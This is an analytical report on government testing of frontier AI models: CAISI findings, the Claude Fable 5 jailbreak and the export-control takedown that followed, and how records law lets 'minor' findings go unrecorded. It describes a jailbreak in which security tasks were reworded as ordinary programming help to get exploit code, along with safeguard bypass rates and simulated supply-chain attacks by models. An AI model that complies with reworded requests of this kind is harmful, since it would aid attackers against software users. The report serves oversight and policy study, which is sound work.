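The date of the GLM-5.3 assessment comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that none of the same attacks worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so CAISI's separate assessment is valuable as a source with less of a stake in the results.

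The office had published three assessments of Chinese models between the June instruction and November 8, when ABC News carried an Associated Press story stating that the office "has stopped publishing its research". That statement is too broad, though it is closer to the truth for American models.

NIST has listed no report devoted to an unreleased American model since its December 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 with the British institute. The gap began about 18 months before the June instruction, so the instruction can't be the only cause. Voluntary agreements that protect companies' confidential information may be another cause.

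Some results for American models do appear as comparisons. The GLM-5.2 report gives a score of 57.2% on ExploitBench for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The report's safeguard tests cover GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, all set up as the public would use them, but not Mythos Preview. The public can therefore see that Mythos Preview was better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, but not what CAISI thought of Mythos Preview's safeguards.

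### How a careful result becomes one line

A short summary can be accurate and still mislead. CAISI's summary states that GLM-5.2's safeguards "allow assistance with agentic cyber exploit development". According to the full report, the model refused none of ten exploit-building tasks but refused most of a separate set of 30 openly malicious requests. Someone who read only the summary might think the model had almost no safeguards against hacking.

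The same summary, CAISI's web version, also keeps some caveats. It includes the word "potentially" when it compares GLM-5.2's resistance to attacks with that of other Chinese models, and the warning about people who run the model themselves. AISI likewise put its main caveat, that the safeguards were off, in the introduction to its December report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Evaluators have less control once other people summarise their work. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), a news story from the day after UK AISI's report, kept the important word "simulations" in its headline. The headline was too short to mention that the classifiers were disabled or that the researchers had designed the scenarios to provoke attacks. Khanna's letter twice quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks,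 but left out the finding that it performed well below the best American models.

An invented example shows how the same thing can happen inside a government.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's notes | "An early version with its classifiers off took over the practice network in 3 of 20 attempts (95% interval: 3% to 38%). The network had no active defenders. We have not tested the final version with its classifiers on." |
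| Agency summary | "With its classifiers off, the model took over a simulated company network in 15% of attempts." |
| Briefing by a worried official | "The model can hack companies without human help." |
| Briefing by an unworried official | "The cyber risk is limited, and safeguards will block misuse." |

The agency summary is accurate, but it doesn't mention that the test used an early version of the model, that the interval was wide or that there were no defenders. The worried official then applies a result from a weakly defended practice network to real companies. The other official assumes the classifiers will work, although nobody has tested them on the final version. Both officials could believe they were simplifying the summary, and a minister who saw only one of the briefings couldn't tell how much had changed.

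A better briefing would be: "An early version of the model, with its classifiers off, sometimes took over a weakly defended practice network. We have not tested the final version's safeguards." This is still short enough for a busy minister, who would then know to ask for a test of those safeguards before the release.

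## What happened when a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 reached the White House?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government forced both off the market after learning of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 had strong protections against misuse for hacking and was available to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

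### Trouble before the release

Officials were already worried about who could use Anthropic's best hacking models. The company had offered the earlier Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to a Washington Post report summarised in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to add, then disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access. One of those 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration believed had ties to China.

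A source quoted in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) said Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of whether officials pressured Anthropic. The White House said the administration threatened export controls after learning of the foreign access, while a source close to Anthropic said the company revoked the access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Jeff Bezos, who owns the Post, is executive chairman of Amazon, which reported the jailbreak.

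Before Fable 5's release, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, but UK AISI developed a more limited one, so the existence of a jailbreak was not new.

Anthropic and the government give different accounts of how officials responded to the release plans. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told officials the June 9 release date several times and nobody objected. Anthropic later claimed the government had explicitly approved the release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had warned the company to treat the release as the first test of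 Executive Order 14409, which was then a week old. Any approval would have been informal, because the order doesn't require approval.

### From Amazon's researchers to the treasury secretary

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its launch. They found that it would do security work its safeguards were supposed to block if they presented the work as ordinary programming help. The model identified several software vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

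Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to banks, although the Treasury doesn't test AI models.

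Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but the restrictions that followed applied only to Anthropic's.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not discuss the details. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn.

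The NSA's role is unclear. Digital Today reported that the administration had the agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. The report doesn't make clear whether the NSA or the White House made that judgement, or what the evidence was sufficient for. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that NSA officials were not involved in the decision on June 12. Both accounts could be true, since NSA analysts could have confirmed that the technique worked without helping to decide how to respond.

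### Ninety minutes on June 12

At about 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat. Anthropic's sources said the officials gave no details. Three calls followed with about six senior officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was limited to one method and not a serious threat. Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision.

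Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a special licence before supplying either model abroad or to anyone who was not a US citizen, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under export-control law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, so the rule covered many of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

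The letter seems to have been intended to take the models offline. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising it would have this effect, and that Lutnick confirmed this was the goal. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers that were not designed for models people access over the internet, and courts have sometimes treated published code as protected speech.

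David Sacks, an adviser to the president and his former AI czar, gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials then reluctantly imposed the controls. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything.

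The disagreement may be partly about what "refused" means. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the only way to comply in time was to withdraw the models, which it didn't do. An official could call this a refusal to deal with the problem, while Anthropic could truthfully say it was willing to discuss a fix.

### Serious or minor?

Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same kind of threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. On this view, the underlying model's capability matters more than what Amazon's researchers got out of it, because the same hole in the safeguards could expose much more in a very capable model than in a weaker one. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable,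 the US Government Restricts it* makes the related point that easily bypassed safeguards on Fable 5 could create risks large enough to justify government intervention.

Anthropic based its rating on the output. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The company calls these probably harmless requests a safety margin. By its definition, Amazon's jailbreak was minor because it got through the margin without unlocking dangerous behaviour. A more serious jailbreak would unlock a specific harmful behaviour.

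To support this rating, Anthropic gave the same work to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic did not report how many attempts each model needed, and one exploit is a very small sample.

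Anthropic's description changed somewhat between June 12 and June 30. At first the company mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that the model had identified, and it later added the exploit code. The difference may be because Anthropic had first reviewed a demonstration and only afterwards the full report, but officials had some reason not to treat its first assessment as final.

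Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read Amazon's research, wrote "It's not a jailbreak" in a post quoted by Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, and argued that defenders need exactly this kind of help. The technique does fit the usual definition of a jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused a direct request and complied with a reworded one. She is more persuasive about what the technique got the model to do. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that the model mainly wrote repairs, which the researchers manually turned into test scripts. It did not chain several flaws into a complete attack, the ability that had made Mythos notable.

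Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter against the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but denied that the models are uniquely good at it.

Several government officials also doubted Amazon's document, calling it misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same worrying abilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Fox Business gave a much more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic and Moussouris, who both read Amazon's research, contradict this, and nobody has published technical evidence for it.

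Anthropic was probably right that the output in Amazon's report was of little use to attackers. Anthropic's tests don't show what else the technique could have made the model do, and the officials couldn't have known that on June 12 either. They would have learned a good deal from a few days of trying variations on more dangerous requests.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Commerce officials planned to meet three of them the next day, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, also held technical meetings. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA told the company the changes weren't good enough.

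On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of trusted US organisations, and wrote that the company had made "significant progress". Fable 5 remained offline. Other agencies had concluded that it could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved it, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

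To fix the problem, Anthropic added a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem without weakening the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that a meaningful fix was impossible but right about the weakening, because the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

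### What CAISI is known to have thought

CAISI doesn't appear to have published any document about Fable 5 or the jailbreak. The public knows its view only through other people, some of whom had an interest in the outcome.

| Reported fact | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline | Transformer | What it found |
| Chris Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities | Transformer, repeating earlier reports | Whether he gave any advice |
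| The Commerce Department's testing "did not reveal significant concerns" | People briefed on the talks, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | Whether the testers were CAISI's, and whether they saw Amazon's technique |
| CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate | An unnamed US official, in Axios | What was wrong with them |
| CAISI's researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic, on June 30 | The researchers' own words and any reservations |

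CAISI is the Commerce Department's testing office, so it very probably did the testing that raised no significant concerns. But that testing took place before officials learned of Amazon's report, and a tester who found no serious problem on June 8 could reasonably have changed their mind on June 12.

The last two rows may be consistent, although they look contradictory. CAISI could have thought the safeguards very strong overall and still wanted Anthropic to close this gap properly. Alternatively, Anthropic may have picked the most flattering part of a longer assessment, or the official may have exaggerated CAISI's objections to justify the delay.

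None of these facts shows how severe CAISI thought the jailbreak was. Praise for the safeguards as a whole does not rate one technique that got past them. The claim that government testers considered the jailbreak minor might be true, but no public evidence supports it.

### Did officials bypass their technical advisers?

The advisers seem to have had little influence on June 12, as Transformer argued. Bessent heard about the finding from a chief executive, and the first deadline came less than a day later. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments can object when they review an ordinary licence application, but a letter like Lutnick's doesn't need their formal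 approval.

Kessler denied that the department had acted on a phone call and testified that it had relied on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. If he meant that CAISI's work supported the letter, his testimony is hard to reconcile with the report that the department's tests had raised no significant concerns. CAISI or the NSA may have produced a second assessment that found greater risk after Amazon's report arrived, but Kessler did not describe one.

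However, officials had to consider more than a technical finding. They could properly ask who else might get the model, whether they trusted the developer to repair it, and how much damage a wrong guess would do. CAISI's engineers have no special authority on the first two questions.

There is some evidence that foreign access mattered. The letter also covered Mythos 5, even though Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. When Fable 5 became available worldwide again, Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also quotes a source who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. But Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak,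 and concern about foreign access to Mythos doesn't explain why Lutnick wanted Fable 5 offline for Americans.

Trust seems to have mattered at least as much. Officials complained to reporters that Anthropic had brushed them off, and one source told Axios that the controls would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A developer's attitude is relevant to safety because the government depends on the developer to fix problems. But concern about that attitude is easy to confuse with political dislike. One official complained that Anthropic had enlisted an expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", though her politics have no bearing on whether her analysis was correct. Sacks denied that the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon had played any part.

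Officials most likely bypassed their technical advisers when they took the models down, but relied on those advisers when deciding whether to restore Fable 5. The wider concerns were legitimate, but the officials handled them badly. They could have shown Anthropic the evidence, asked for a short pause and had CAISI and the NSA test the technique during the pause. If Anthropic had still refused, the case for compulsion would have been much stronger.

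The episode gives developers mixed incentives. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the government has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary process, so more of them may submit models for testing. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that companies may also become less willing to talk to the government about possible vulnerabilities.

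## Why can a judgement that an issue is minor leave no public trace?

The Fable 5 jailbreak is well documented because officials treated it as serious. The commerce secretary wrote letters to impose, loosen and lift controls, and Anthropic described the classifier it built in response. If officials had agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, nobody would have needed to write any of this, and the public might never have heard of it.

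A judgement can be missing from the public record for different reasons, and the reason determines whether anyone can recover it.

| What happened | Example | What a request for records can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the judgement down | A tester mentions a weakness on a call, and everyone agrees to ignore it | Nothing |
| The agency wrote it down and keeps it secret | A rating in a classified cyber test | Release of all or part of it, if the grounds for secrecy fail |
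| The agency published its conclusion without the reasons | "Testing raised no significant concerns" | Release of the reasons, if someone wrote them down and no exemption covers them |

Outsiders often can't tell whether testers judged an issue minor. Forlini (2026) reported that in July 2026 Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. CAISI has published no report on that model. CAISI's testers may have found nothing, found something and thought it minor, reported a serious problem in secret, or not tested the model at all.

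### Two findings in one agency

Suppose a government team tests an unreleased model, and two specialists each find a wording that gets past the model's safeguards in 14 of 20 tries. One wording makes the model write working attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed. The other makes it explain an old attack that two public models will also explain. The team rates the new attacks as serious and the old attack as minor.

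| Stage | New attacks, rated serious | Old attack, rated minor |
|---|---|---|
| Run logs | 20 attempts | 20 attempts |
| Specialist's notes | Two pages, shared with the team | One line in a private file |
| Message to the developer | Written report with the exact wording | A remark on the weekly call |
| Response | New classifier and a week's delay | None |
| Retest | Results before and after the fix | None |
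| Briefing for officials | A paragraph and a recommendation | Left out to save space |
| System card | A sentence on the weakness and the fix | Nothing |
| What remains two years later | Several documents in at least two organisations | The logs, if the agency has kept them |

In this example, the developer's engineers need a written report to fix the serious weakness, managers need a reason for the delay, and someone has to check that the fix works. The old attack gets a line at most because nobody has a reason to write more, not because anyone is hiding anything.

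Suppose that two years later, criminals use wording much like that of the old attack, and it gets the model to do far more than the specialist had tried. An investigator asks whether the government missed it. If the testers found it and rated it minor, they misjudged it, and the agency needs a better way to rate findings. If they never found it, the agency needs more attempts or better elicitation. The summary, the briefing and the system card would look the same in both cases, so the investigator can't use them to tell which happened.

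The investigator also can't estimate from public documents whether testers more likely missed the weakness or found it and rated it minor. Suppose 100 tested models have the weakness. Testers find it in 60 of them, rate it serious in 10 and minor in 50, and miss it in the other 40. If only the serious findings are published, the public sees 10 cases. It would also see 10 cases if the testers had found the weakness in only those 10 models and missed it in the other 90.

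The missing ratings also make it hard for the agency to learn from its mistakes. If 3 of the 50 minor ratings later prove badly wrong, the error rate is 6%, but nobody can calculate it without a list of the 50. The agency can review its serious ratings to see which delays were unnecessary, but it has no similar way to find out how often it underrated an issue.

### What American officials must write down

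The Federal Records Act requires the head of each agency to "make and preserve records containing adequate and proper documentation" of the agency's decisions, policies and essential transactions. National Archives regulations extend this duty to substantive decisions that officials reach orally, including by phone.

An agency could argue, though, that one specialist's judgement that an issue is minor isn't a substantive decision. The rule on working files, such as drafts and rough notes, requires an agency to keep them only if their author circulated them for official purposes and they contain unique information that helps explain a decision. The single line about the old attack never left the specialist's private file, so the specialist can probably delete it.

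Enforcement is also weak. The National Archives can press an agency to improve, and the attorney general can sue to recover records that someone has unlawfully removed. But courts have generally not let private citizens sue over an official's failure to write something down.

Discussions on messaging apps can also be hard to trace. An official who does government business on a private account must copy the message to an official one within 20 days, but little may be released later. Democracy Forward (2026), a legal advocacy group, described one case in a June 2026 letter to the National Archives. It had asked for details of the Signal chats that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and his former chief of staff used for official business, and received undated screenshots with some of the chat groups' names blacked out as deliberative.

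White House records fall under a different law, the Presidential Records Act, which covers the president and his closest staff. The public can't request these records until five years after he leaves office. The administration has tried to do away with that law, and appeals judges questioned its lawyer sharply at an October hearing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. American Oversight, one of the groups fighting the administration in court, presents the opposing view in *Presidential Records are Public Records* (2026).

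CAISI officials were due to move in October to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both offices accept requests under the Freedom of Information Act, so moving staff there wouldn't by itself put their records out of reach. But ONCD does not handle requests for the White House Office, where the president's closest advisers work, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page. If a tester briefs one of those advisers in person and nobody at an agency makes a note, there is no record for the public to request.

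### What the Freedom of Information Act reaches

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The Supreme Court held in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980) that the law doesn't require agencies to create or keep those records. Someone who asks why CAISI considered a jailbreak minor can get only the records it already has.

The requester also has to describe the records well enough for staff to find them, which is difficult when nobody has mentioned the finding in public. A request for every finding rated minor would be clear enough only if the agency labels its findings that way.

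The Act has nine exemptions, and four of them matter most for AI tests.

| Exemption | What it covers | Important limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information properly classified under a presidential order to protect national defence or foreign policy | Officials may not classify something just to avoid embarrassment | A score from the NSA's cyber tests |
| 3 | Information that another statute exempts from disclosure | That statute must require secrecy or set criteria for it | Information about the NSA's activities |
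| 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government | The agency's own opinions don't count unless they reveal such information | A developer's description of its classifier |
| 5 | Internal memos that someone suing the agency could not obtain in court | The protection for advice ends after 25 years and generally excludes facts | A reviewer's advice that a finding is minor |

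Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release any part it can reasonably separate. Since 2016, it has been able to withhold information only if it foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or the law forbids disclosure. If a memo is unclassified, a requester might therefore receive "The model complied in 14 of 20 tries", which is a fact, but not "we consider this minor", which is an opinion.

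The exemptions can overlap. In a 2025 case about the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Exemptions 1 and 3 both depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods, according to a Department of Justice summary. A 1959 statute also lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. An agency may even refuse to say whether a record exists if the answer would itself reveal a secret, so the requester still doesn't know whether anyone found the weakness.

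Export-control law has its own secrecy provision, which could matter for the records of the Fable 5 dispute. In a 2026 case noted by FOIA Advisor, a court rejected a requester's reading of that provision.

### Is "no action" advice or a decision?

Disputes over releasing an unclassified rating will mostly be about Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act. This exemption includes the deliberative process privilege, which covers advice that officials receive before they make a decision but not the decision itself. Two Supreme Court cases help show whether the privilege might cover a reviewer's opinion.

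*NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1975), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned the National Labor Relations Board, which hears charges of unfair labour practices. The board's general counsel decides whether a charge goes forward, and nobody can appeal a refusal to the board. Sears asked for the memos in which the general counsel's office explained these decisions to its regional directors.

The Court ruled that the agency had to disclose memos telling a regional director to drop a charge, because the director had to obey and the memo was therefore a final opinion that ended the matter. The agency could withhold memos telling the director to file a complaint, because these opened a case that the board still had to decide and contained the lawyers' plans for it. The decision to do nothing was therefore the one the public could read about, which is the reverse of what usually happens to AI findings.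 The labour board still posts memos directing dismissals on its *Advice Memos* page and cites the Sears case as the reason.

The Court added that an agency which expressly adopts an internal memo in a final opinion can no longer use Exemption 5 to withhold it. If CAISI announced that it considered a jailbreak minor "for the reasons in the reviewer's memo", it would probably have to release the memo unless another exemption applied. An agency that wanted to keep its reasons private would be safer leaving those words out.

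According to a footnote in the opinion, from April 1971 the general counsel no longer wrote a separate appeals memo when he upheld a decision not to file a complaint. He instead put a fuller explanation in the letter to the person who had made the charge, so the reasons were still recorded. When a government tests an AI model, there is usually no such person waiting for a reply.

The more recent case supports secrecy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was planning a rule on the structures that draw in cooling water for power plants and factories, and had to consult two wildlife agencies about endangered species. Their staff drafted opinions that the rule would put species in jeopardy. The agencies never issued the drafts. The EPA changed the rule, and the wildlife agencies approved the new version. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, requested the drafts.

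The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the government in March 2021. It held that the privilege can cover a draft even if the draft contains the agency's last view of a proposal (SCOTUSblog, *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club*). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that these drafts came last only because they "died on the vine" (quoted in Romoser, 2021, *In Barrett's first majority opinion, court sides with government in FOIA dispute*). A judge has to ask whether the agency treated the document as its settled position. The privilege does not apply if the agency has disguised a final decision as a draft.

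That safeguard may be hard to use. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A “Draft of a Draft” or a “Charade”* reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service held 6,829 formal consultations between 2008 and 2015 but issued only two final opinions that found jeopardy. A draft was usually enough to make the other agency change its plans. The figures come from a brief by environmental groups that supported the Sierra Club, but they show how serious objections can leave no public trace too. In the same way, a dangerous fault can go unreported when an evaluation report covers only the repaired model.

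If a manager with authority to close the matter writes "minor, no action needed", the note resembles the dismissal memos in the Sears case, because no decision remains for it to influence. The government could reply that those memos settled legal charges, whereas a voluntary test doesn't determine anyone's legal rights. That is a good argument against having to publish every such note automatically. It is less convincing when someone requests a particular note, because the privilege still applies only if the note came before a decision.

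If a specialist writes "I think this is minor" to the manager, who files the memo and does nothing, the situation is closer to the Sierra Club case. The memo is the final document only because nobody wrote a later one. In *Renegotiation Board v. Grumman Aircraft*, decided the same day as Sears, the Court held that reports from regional boards counted as advice when only a national board could decide. A specialist who can't close a finding is in a similar position to those regional boards.

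A formal decision to take no action is therefore probably final, while an unanswered memo is probably still advice. An agency gets the best legal protection if it never formally closes its minor findings, whether or not it intends to hide them. No court seems to have applied these cases to an AI evaluation, and a judge could rule differently.

### Protect Democracy v. ONCD

The main lawsuit about the secrecy of American AI testing concerns the rules for reviewing models rather than the results. On August 7, 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy sent requests to ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the voluntary framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It also asked for the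 terms, members and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy appealed the next day, according to one of its lawyers in the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026). The group sued all four agencies on September 1. In their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues asked the court to order the agencies to release the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

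Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group does not want classified information. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the executive order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The first documents arrived in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, almost entirely blacked out. They still showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

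In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, records that disclosed the terms of GOLD EAGLE to AI companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get models early, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides had reached an agreement that month. Such agreements usually settle what an agency will search for and when it will answer, but leave it free to claim exemptions.

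The answer came on October 30. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. It also supplied a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the grounds for secrecy. Bot Mutiny summarised the contents:

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
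| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs that identify trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's case for withholding looks weakest for the framework. An official called it unclassified in August, but by October the government was claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The official may have been wrong, or the document may contain a few classified details. Officials may also have classified it after the request arrived, which the classification rules allow if a senior official directs it. Unless the whole document is classified, it is hard to see why the government could not release a single sentence from its seven pages.

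Exemption 5 is also a poor fit for a finished document that officials reviewed with companies, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported they did on August 4. The government relies partly on a separate privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge refused to apply that privilege to a widely circulated, unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid.

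The government has a stronger case for withholding the draft executive order, because the Sierra Club ruling protects drafts. The government cited this draft as the record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The public can therefore read the final order but not the legal discussion behind it.

The government says the names in the emails about trusted partners came from confidential customer lists, which makes its use of Exemption 4 plausible. Its claim under Exemption 3 relies on a 2015 cybersecurity law that protects threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government. A customer list isn't obviously either. The emails' dates suggest that officials were still clearing partners for early access six weeks after they had finished the framework.

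Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and there seems to have been none by early December. A judge could accept the index, order more detail or read the pages in private. In a separate case on October 22, a federal appeals court revived part of a claim that the disaster agency FEMA relies on "secret rules", according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*. That decision doesn't bind the judge in Washington, but it may encourage challenges to other unpublished rules.

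Protect Democracy did not ask for test results or severity ratings, so even a complete victory would not reveal any. Anyone who wanted them would first have to work out where to send a request because, according to Axios, the framework spreads the review among various officials rather than giving it to one office. The framework also calls for detailed logs of who accesses the models, but nothing public suggests that it requires similar logs of what those people conclude.

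### The British and European rules

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to UK AISI because the institute is part of a government department. The department can withhold information to protect national security, commercial interests, the development of policy or frank advice, but it must weigh the public interest in disclosure each time. Information from or about GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre, has much stronger protection because the department does not have to weigh the public interest. Information that a developer supplied in confidence also has strong protection if releasing it would give the developer grounds to sue.

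Britain has no general statute requiring officials to record their decisions. Under a code of practice, public bodies should keep the records they need, but a reviewer who calls an issue minor in a meeting and makes no note has probably broken no law.

In the EU, Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public access to the Commission's documents. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It can withhold internal opinions even after a decision if their release would seriously undermine its decision-making. Article 78 of the AI Act separately requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code that it obtains under the Act.

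EU law also requires EU institutions to give reasons for their formal legal acts. The Commission would have to explain a fine against a developer, but if its AI Office examined a model and did nothing, there would usually be no act to explain. However, EU judges have been fairly strict about missing records. In May 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could not simply say it did not have text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer, but had to give a credible explanation of why it could not find them.

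### The case for silence

A published weakness can help attackers even if the reviewer called it minor. Small weaknesses can combine, so a list of 30 might contain the three an attacker needs. If the model's weights are public, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

This is a good reason to keep the exact wording of a jailbreak secret, but a weaker reason to hide that testers found one, how they rated it and roughly why. If a finding is minor because anyone can get the same help from a public model, an attacker learns little from reading that. An agency that expects disclosure to do great damage should check whether "minor" was the right rating. Officials can also split their answer into unclassified and classified parts. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requested an unclassified reply about the standards for restricting models, with a classified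 annex if necessary.

Staff may also be less candid if they expect strangers to read their notes. A reviewer who fears press coverage of a missed danger may rate everything serious, or give tentative opinions only by phone, which would leave even fewer records. Courts protect internal advice largely to preserve this candor. The Supreme Court reasoned in the Sears case that releasing the explanation of a finished decision does not intrude on the discussion that came before it. That is only partly convincing, because reviewers know as they write that their notes may later be released. Removing names helps less in an office with only two virologists, since readers could easily guess who wrote a note.

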